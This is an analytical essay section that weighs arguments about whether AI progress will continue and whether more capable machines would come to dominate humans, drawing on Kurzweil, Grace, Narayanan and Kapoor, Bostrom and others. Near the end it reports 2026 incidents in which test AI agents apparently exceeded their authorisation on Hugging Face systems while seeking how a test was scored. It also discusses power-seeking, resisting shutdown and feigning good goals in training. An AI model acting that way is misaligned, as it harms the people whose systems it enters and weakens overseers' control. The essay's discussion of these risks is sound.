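Ray Kurzweil is a useful test case because he published many dated predictions. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 86 percent correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers independently judge his predictions for 2009, and they found about as many wrong as right. In a second exercise, volunteers assessed about a hundred of his predictions for 2019. They rated more than half false and about a quarter true or partly true.

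Kurzweil's predictions had mixed results after ten years and poor results after twenty, which fits the pattern in the cost data, though for a different reason. Many of his predictions were about how people would use technology, such as that they would dictate most of their writing to computers. Predictions of this kind can fail even if the hardware arrives on time.

We can check his prediction about hardware more directly. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain, by about 2023. In late 2022, Nvidia released a graphics card for about $1,600 that performed roughly 8 × 10¹³ ordinary calculations a second. Per dollar, that is about 1/400 of what he predicted, or about 1/50 if we count the less precise arithmetic that AI programs can use. At the pace Kurzweil expected, computers would close the gap in five to eight years, but the gap exists because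 they improved more slowly than that. His best-known date, 2029 for human-level AI, has not arrived yet.

### Recent forecasts about AI

In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI results a year ahead. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to reach about 13 percent by June 2022, but it reached 50 percent. Progress was slower than they had forecast on another test, which measured whether image classifiers can resist deliberate tampering.

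The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. It asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record on other questions, how likely an AI was to perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts said about 9 percent and the superforecasters about 2 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. One surprise doesn't discredit a 9 percent forecast, but participants also underestimated progress on several other AI benchmarks.

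The scenario *AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025. It describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming far more capable than people by the end of 2027. It predicted that the best models would solve 85 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by the middle of 2025, but they solved about 75 percent. When members of the team graded the scenario early in 2026, they found that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. If everything continued at that pace, events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen in the first half of 2029. They were grading their own work, though the result was unfavorable to them, and the measurable quantities may not be the ones that matter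 most.

The forecasts erred in opposite directions, but the errors do not cancel out, because the forecasts were about different things. The panels were predicting scores on particular tests, which companies work hard to raise once a test becomes prominent. *AI 2027* depended on a chain of developments happening on time, including AI speeding up AI research. A forecaster could therefore expect, without contradiction, that test scores will beat the experts' predictions and that the wider consequences will come later than in the scenario.

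In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) predict that the current wave of AI will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental innovation arrives. They estimate that it was growing fastest in about 2024. They fit a series of S-curves to the cumulative number of notable AI systems since 1950, and check the result against counts of AI papers and other data. But the number of systems or papers does not measure what the systems can do. A field could publish fewer papers while its best model improved faster than ever. Their figures for AI systems also end in 2023, just before the supposed peak in growth.

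### Which height matters

Even if a trend continues exactly as forecast, we may not be able to tell from it when anything important will happen. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, they say that extending a graph of AI progress "doesn't help us", because nobody knows where on the graph AI becomes able to do this. Better algorithms could also make the graph irrelevant. They consider it hard to predict when a company will use a given amount of computing to train an AI, and say that the book keeps to easier questions.

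Their position is consistent, since a doctor can be sure that an untreated disease will kill a patient without knowing the month. Jin and colleagues list Yudkowsky among those who have predicted a date for the singularity, in his case 2021. But the position weakens arguments from steady progress. If nobody can say how far the trend must go before machines become dangerous, the trend is no evidence that the dangerous level is close, or that present methods will reach it. Support for those claims has to come from an argument about what such machines would do.

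This problem did not arise in chess because officials had already rated the human champions. In most other fields, people find out what a task requires only as machines get better at it. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay from Second Thoughts, argues that the finish line for human-level AI recedes almost as fast as researchers approach it. Its main example is the self-driving car. Engineers can't discover the problems caused by windblown rubbish until the car can stay in its lane, and it has to drive millions of miles before they learn about fire hoses, wet concrete and pranksters who put traffic cones on the bonnet. Good early results therefore made the remaining work look smaller than it was.

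The essay described self-driving cars as "still not ready for prime time" sixteen years after a promising contest in 2007. Less than two years later, Waymo was selling more than 200,000 driverless rides a week in American cities. Its service still covered only certain areas, but the list of difficulties had turned out to be long but finite. Such unforeseen difficulties are a reason to expect forecasts based on early successes to come true late, but they do not show that the forecasts will never come true. They also help to explain how an AI can pass an examination that once seemed to require human understanding and still be unable to do the job that the examination qualifies people for.

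### Whether trend arguments make AI look inevitable

People have been extending technological trends to infinity for more than a century. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration", which he later applied to thought. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that disputes about the future of AI are mostly disagreements about how history works and depend less on technical knowledge than the public assumes.

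Fisher and Severini distinguish people who think AI will inevitably transform society from those who think it merely likely. Kurzweil, in the first group, has called the singularity humanity's "destiny". Bostrom, in the second, says the transformation would require current trends to continue and superintelligence to be feasible, and that neither is guaranteed. The argument from steady progress sounds like Bostrom's view when someone lists its premises, but like Kurzweil's when they say machines "must" eventually take over.

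Extending a trend line cannot show that a likely outcome is inevitable. But the dispute is about evidence as well as philosophies of history. Nagy and colleagues and Farmer and Lafond measured how reliable certain trends are, and anyone can check the results, whatever they believe about history. A forecast is also not false just because the person making it finds it inspiring or frightening.

Their more serious worry is that belief in the trend helps to keep it going. A company or government that thinks powerful AI is inevitable has a reason to build it before its rivals do. Moore's law worked partly this way. Chip makers published shared plans based on the expected doubling, and each had to keep up or lose customers to competitors. AI companies likewise buy chips years ahead because they expect better models to follow. Past progress in AI therefore partly reflects what investors believed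 about future progress, and progress could slow if they changed their minds, even without a technical obstacle.

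## Whether more capable machines would dominate humans

Even if the trends continue and machines become better than people at everything anyone can test, the argument from steady progress would still need support for its fifth premise, that humans then lose the final say over what happens. The dispute is about where power comes from and what people would do as machines became more capable.

### Whether machines can be "smarter than humans"

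In a 2017 essay, the technology writer Kevin Kelly calls superhuman AI a myth. He thinks intelligence consists of many separate abilities, so nobody could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in most other ways. Kelly expects machines to have similarly mixed abilities. He points out that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, yet no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

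The comparison supports Kelly's case less than he thinks. A group of machines could be powerful without any one of them being best at everything, just as an army can win without a soldier who can do every job. Cranes and trains never took control, because people had to decide what they lifted and where they went. Planning and coordinating are therefore the abilities that matter most for dominance, and Kelly gives no reason why machines could not acquire them.

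He also argued that a general-purpose mind could never match specialised ones, because engineers always have to trade one strength against another. This still holds in chess, where the best programs do nothing but play chess. In other areas the argument has held up poorly. The models that lead Epoch's index can translate, write software and solve mathematics problems, each better than most of the earlier specialised programs.

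His better argument is against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and medical experiments would still have to wait for cells to grow. So even a very intelligent machine could not produce a new weapon or a cure overnight by thinking alone. But the need for experiments, like Thorstad's bottlenecks, only slows machines down. It would not protect people several decades later if machines were running the laboratories by then. Kelly says that he could be wrong and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity is greater than zero.

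### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept much more of the argument from steady progress than Kelly does. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they say that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that this has to give AI power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have almost the same biology as their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is another such tool. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and they doubt that AI alone will ever be much more capable than those people.

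Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes a similar point by comparing two imaginary people. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American of this century, can have drinks delivered from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from other people's discoveries and institutions, and hardly at all from his own intelligence. Grace adds that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the twentieth century, working on it. A machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would likewise be no match for a whole society.

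Grace does not find this entirely reassuring, because she guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating with one another. There could also be a great many of them. She thinks AI systems probably couldn't take over the world if together they were slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million present-day civilisations. Most tests of AI compare one machine with one person, so they are of little use for deciding between these cases.

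Narayanan and Kapoor admit that people with tools are sometimes no better than the tools alone. In chess, a human who works with a program can hardly do better than play its moves. They think such cases are rare because few real tasks depend on calculating quickly. They make two testable predictions: AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

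The second prediction already looks less comforting than it did. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that giving to charity is a poor test because people often do it voluntarily, so these findings don't refute them. But a system could gain a lot of influence without persuading anyone to act against their own interests, just as a politician can win elections by convincing voters that a policy is good for them.

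### How people could keep machines from gaining power

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to disaster into two steps, in which AI systems first become capable enough to acquire great power and then use it against people. Researchers who fear superintelligence usually expect the first step to happen and try to prevent the second by giving machines the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the first. They propose giving each system access only to what it needs for its task, making its actions reversible, auditing it, and installing circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a set limit. They reject requiring a person to approve every decision, because the person would end up approving everything without looking, or the company would lose business to less careful competitors.

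Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of this control to come from the market, since customers won't pay for AI that keeps making mistakes. In their example of self-driving cars, Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving division after neglecting safety. However, a self-driving car that hits somebody makes the news, which hurts its maker. Market pressure would act much more slowly against a system that made its owner richer while gradually weakening everybody else's influence. They also leave out military AI because, they say, it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. That is reasonable in an essay about the economy, but dominance depends in large part on who controls weapons.

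They also argue that people will have plenty of time to adapt. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity because their owners first had to reorganize the buildings and the work. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill people. A tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate when its developer tested it but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In testing, it had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

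They have kept to this view as AI has improved. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which they wrote with others, proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that he still expects the large effects to take decades.

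Slow adoption delays a loss of control but does not prevent one. Horses lost their work gradually, over several decades. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually, at least at first, but says it does not follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. Another critic argues in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* that when machines replaced muscle, people could turn to work that needed brains, but it is not obvious what they would turn to when machines replace brains.

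Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will specify what machines should do and check that they do it. This seems plausible as long as people can judge the results. They don't claim it will last forever, and they say they don't know what comes after the world they describe. Their forecast therefore covers some decades, while the argument from steady progress is about what happens eventually, however long it takes.

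### Whether humans control the resources

The most direct reply to the fifth premise comes from *Life Before Earth* (2013), a paper mostly about the origin of life by the geneticist Alexei Sharov and the biologist Richard Gordon. They argue that technology cannot compete with humans, who control the resources and "would not allow technical agents to take over". They qualify this, much as Butler did in 1863, by saying that machines are harmless until they can fully reproduce themselves, which in 2013 only computer viruses could do.

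That condition is only partly met today. A program can copy itself onto any computer it can access, but making more computers still requires mines, factories and power stations that depend on human workers. For now, this dependence gives people strong control over machines. That control would weaken if robots took over most of this work, and companies have strong reasons to want that.

The bigger weakness is treating humans as a single group. Companies, governments and individuals control resources separately, and they compete. If one investment fund lets an AI system trade without supervision and makes more money, other funds have a reason to do the same, even if they would all prefer that nobody did. Competition could therefore lead people who would never let a machine take over to hand it one decision after another.

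Machines' lack of legal rights could slow this down. Grace points out that AI systems will probably not receive wages, hold property or vote, so the income from their work will go to their owners. A person who was cleverer than everyone else but couldn't own anything, sign a contract or be believed in court would have a hard time becoming powerful. This protection is weaker when owners can no longer check a machine's advice, as with the farmer who kept the legal right to overrule his machine but could not tell when he should.

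### What comparative advantage protects

Even if machines become better than people at every kind of work, people might still have jobs. Suppose that an hour of AI time produces either 100 units of research or 20 units of care, and that an hour of human time produces 1 unit of either. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 5 units of research for each unit of care it provides, while a person gives up only 1, so people have a comparative advantage in care.

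Suppose that the AI's owner needs 20 units of care. The AI could spend an hour providing them and do no research. Alternatively, the AI could spend that hour producing 100 units of research, and the owner could pay 20 people 3 units each for an hour of care. Everyone gains from this trade. The owner gets all the care and keeps 40 units of research, and each person gets 3 units of research for an hour in which they could have produced only 1.

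The gain can be small, however. If anyone can rent an hour of AI time for $1, and that hour produces 20 units of care, then a buyer who cares only about price will pay a person at most 5 cents per unit. Moving from research to care would raise the person's pay from 1 cent an hour to 5 cents, which is still too little to live on.

| Price of an hour of AI time | Most a person can earn in an hour of research | Most a person can earn in an hour of care |
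|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| $20 | $0.20 | $1.00 |
| $300 | $3.00 | $15.00 |

Wages therefore depend on how scarce AI time is. If chips and electricity were in short supply, and research so valuable that people would pay $300 for an hour of AI time, a carer could earn up to $15. But that price would encourage companies to build more chips and power stations, which would lower the price. If instead the machines' owners kept outbidding everyone else for land and electricity, then food and housing would become more expensive, and $15 would buy less.

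The calculation treats care from a machine as equal to care from a person, but many patients might not. Some would pay much more for human company, just as people still watch human chess players although programs play better. Such work could survive however cheap AI time became, though nobody knows how much there would be.

Comparative advantage concerns whether people's work is useful to the economy, and doesn't directly determine who is in charge. A carer may earn a good wage and have no influence over how the machines are run, and a pensioner who hasn't worked for twenty years can still vote. The two questions are connected only if people's political power depends on others needing their work.

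### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did their work, a refusal would matter much less.

For example, suppose taxes on wages supply 80 percent of a government's revenue. A general strike that halves wages for a year costs the government 40 percent of its revenue, so it has a strong reason to negotiate. If taxes on wages supply only 10 percent, and taxes on AI companies supply most of the rest, the same strike costs it 5 percent. The strikers have the same rights in both cases but much less bargaining power in the second.

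States that depend on oil revenue offer a partial precedent. Many of them tax their citizens lightly and give them little say in government. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that people who already have political power can keep it when the state depends less on their work. The comparison is imperfect because Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, while Kulveit and his co-authors describe a world in which a state might not need people in any of these roles.

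"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that losses of human influence in different parts of society would reinforce one another. Companies that depend on AI would lobby for laws that suit them, and AI systems that produce most of the news and entertainment would affect what voters want. People therefore couldn't rely on the government to correct the economy, or on public opinion to correct the government. They could lose control gradually, without any machine having hostile aims, as somebody at each step replaces a person with a cheaper or better machine.

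This is the strongest case for the fifth premise because it relies on ordinary motives that we can already observe. Its weak point is the assumption that people would not act while they still could. Voters in most democracies could pass laws to reserve certain decisions for people, tax the owners of machines or forbid AI in parts of the government, and they would have decades to do it if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of adoption. Kulveit and his co-authors would answer that a country that did this might fall behind its rivals. That answer is more convincing for armies and exporters than for courts and schools, where a country can tolerate being less efficient than its neighbours.

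Whether machines would dominate also depends on who gains the power that most people lose. If a few owners kept firm control of the machines, humans would still dominate the world, although nearly all of them would have lost their influence. For machines to dominate, the owners would have to lose control as well, perhaps because any owner who overruled the machines would go out of business. Competition might put a small company in that position, but an owner without serious rivals could make some bad decisions and stay in business.

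### Gorillas, goals and strategic advantage

Others fear that machines would take power directly. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell compares humans facing more intelligent machines to gorillas. The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to humans, and gorillas now survive only where people allow them to. They are much stronger than people, but that did not help them against a more intelligent species. Russell thinks humans could keep control over more intelligent machines if they built the machines to remain uncertain about what humans want, and therefore to let humans correct them.

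Magnus Vinding objects to comparisons of this kind in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* and other essays. Humans differ from other apes mainly because they have language, learn from one another and cooperate, and these abilities allowed them to develop science. Vinding calls this a step from zero to one that nobody can repeat. For example, a better theory of evolution would be a much smaller advance than having a theory at all. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly, whereas people can understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own.

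If Vinding is right, humans would not be as helpless as gorillas, who never knew what was happening to them. But humans could still lose to machines they understood, just as grandmasters lose to chess programs even though they can usually explain afterwards why a move was strong. The more important difference from the gorillas' case is that people design and train the machines, and Russell's own solution depends on this.

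Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, since intelligence does not guarantee good values. More resources would usually help the system achieve its goal, and being switched off would usually hinder it. The system would therefore have a reason to gain resources and resist interference, and it might behave well only until it was strong enough to resist openly. If it got far enough ahead of everyone else, it would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough to take over the world.

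Grace doubts each of these steps, starting with the idea of a goal. A thermostat has a goal in a weak sense, but it does not acquire resources to pursue it. Many useful systems fall between a thermostat and a machine that would do anything to keep the room at 68 degrees, and they pursue a goal only in familiar ways. If the extreme kind is dangerous, buyers have a reason to prefer the milder kind, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who try to help the company in unexpected ways.

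Grace also questions whether the goals would be as bad as Bostrom fears. People who try to write down human values from memory may leave out something essential, as a child drawing a face may forget the nose. But programs that learn faces from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose, and a machine that learned values from many examples might get them about right. The one serious exception she sees is a system that understands it is in training and only pretends to have the right goals. A goal would also have to reach far into the future to make a takeover worthwhile. For example, someone who only wants to win their current timed chess game has no reason to gather resources for playing better later.

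Even a machine with bad, long-term goals would have to consider whether taking over was worth the effort. Grace says that controlling the universe would help somewhat in her search for romance, but would take a ridiculous amount of effort. The same might be true of most machines and most goals. This argument gets weaker as machines become more capable, because taking over gets easier. If Bostrom's machine already has a decisive advantage, taking over may be easy enough to be worthwhile.

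Grace replies that intelligence alone may not produce such an advantage. Elephants don't rule gnats. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, which does not amount to domination. Money, allies and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and machines might start with none of them. The elephant and income examples are weaker than this last point, because elephants and gnats hardly compete for anything, and the people whose incomes she compares all live under laws that stop the cleverest from taking what they want.

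Finally, she applies the argument to corporations. They pursue profit, they can do things that no individual could, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals society wants. By the same reasoning they should have taken over the world, yet most people regard them as a manageable problem. One can reply that corporations consist of people, who may refuse orders or inform the police. Grace argues that the argument about AI must then state this difference. But the difference makes AI look more dangerous than corporations, because a company run by machines would have no staff who might refuse. She considers the risk a reasonable concern but does not see how anyone could think disaster overwhelmingly likely.

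### The incidents and pauses of 2026

Until recently, both sides had to argue mostly from analogies. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing and had meant to keep isolated acted outside their authorisation on the real systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face told it. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training its latest models after further incidents. Soon afterwards, OpenAI decided for safety reasons not to release its newest model. Anthropic, whose models had also exceeded their authorisation in tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

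Experts disagree about how autonomous the models were in the July incident. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that no language model had shown so much autonomy in a cyber operation before. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that the models have no autonomy or intent, and that basic engineering precautions would have prevented the incident. She thinks talk of rogue machines lets the company avoid responsibility while making its product sound powerful.

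Khlaaf may well be right about the precautions, but the agents could still have been autonomous, just as a dog that gets out through a gate its owner left open still chooses where to run. Whether the agents had intentions in a deeper sense matters little for the question of dominance, because they did something that nobody had asked for and that their developer did not want.

As far as anyone can tell, the agents' goal was small and short-term. Gary Marcus wrote soon afterwards, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, that they were looking for the answers to a test. METR investigated and concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be finding out how the test was scored. Bostrom's supporters can fairly point out that even such a goal led the agents to take access nobody had given them, which is also evidence against Grace's suggestion that AI systems might stick to the patterns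 of behaviour their makers intended. But it is not evidence that AI systems have long-term goals, or that they could hold on to power once people tried to stop them.

People who doubt the fifth premise can point to the response to the intrusion. Marcus reports that Hugging Face's security team detected it with the help of its own AI agents, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI should be compared with people who use AI. OpenAI then delayed its work and gave up a product that would have made money. So people at the leading companies can still stop their machines, and sometimes do so at considerable cost.

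But these were fairly easy cases. When a company pauses a training run, it loses time and money, but no hospital or bank stops working. Stopping would be harder once AI systems did most of the work in a whole industry. Anthropic says that Claude already leads about a quarter of its research. The companies also paused voluntarily, and a company with less money or a closer rival might have decided differently. The pauses of 2026 therefore show that people have control now, but they are weak evidence about whether people would keep it once they depended on the machines.

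The incident also exposes a gap in the argument from slow adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan had partly acknowledged it in May, when they wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that their argument about jobs rests on slow adoption but their argument about misuse does not, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change their habits. An AI agent that acts without permission doesn't have to wait either. In both cases, safety depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from better AI. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen defences throughout society than restrict which models companies may release, because restrictions create a single barrier and rivals can usually match the best models within months.

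In September, public attention moved from the incidents to predictions of disaster. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this within ten years at more than 10 percent, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called that estimate "not unreasonable". The article criticizes journalists for accepting such claims because they came from people who build AI.

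The complaint is partly justified. People who train AI models know a lot about how the models behave but have no special knowledge of how armies, courts and markets would respond to them, and the fifth premise depends on both. But the researchers could still be right, whatever their motives. Hubinger's 10 percent is best treated as one informed person's judgment, because there is no record of similar events from which to calculate it.

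### A future led by AI need not come soon or suddenly

Vinding argues that even if AI will one day dominate the world, this need not happen soon or all at once, although people who expect AI to dominate often assume that it will. The change could take many decades or even centuries. He thinks it is more likely to be gradual, partly because recent trends in computer hardware and economic growth show little sign of explosive growth. Even rapid progress would not imply that a single system would take over, because many AI systems could grow together, as the companies in an economy do.

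Vinding also notes that the phrase "dominated by AI" can describe many different futures. An AI system might hold as much power as a democratic government, which shares power with courts, companies and voters. Or it might have total power, which not even the government of North Korea has. The phrase could also cover a future like Kurzweil's, in which humans stay in charge by merging with their machines. Many people who dread an AI with total power would be content with either of the other futures.

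Much of the case against the fifth premise concerns speed. Kelly's point about experiments, Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on adoption and Grace's remarks about the Manhattan Project make it unlikely that a machine will seize control within days of becoming more intelligent than people. They give much less reason to doubt the kind of slow loss of influence that Kulveit and his co-authors describe.

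A slow change gives people more time to notice it and pass laws against it, but it may also give them less reason to act in any particular year. Vinding warns that a gradual process could still end with one set of values fixed permanently. He therefore thinks people who want to influence such a future should consider working on institutions and social values as well as on the machines, since laws and customs can affect many AI systems at once, including ones nobody has designed yet.
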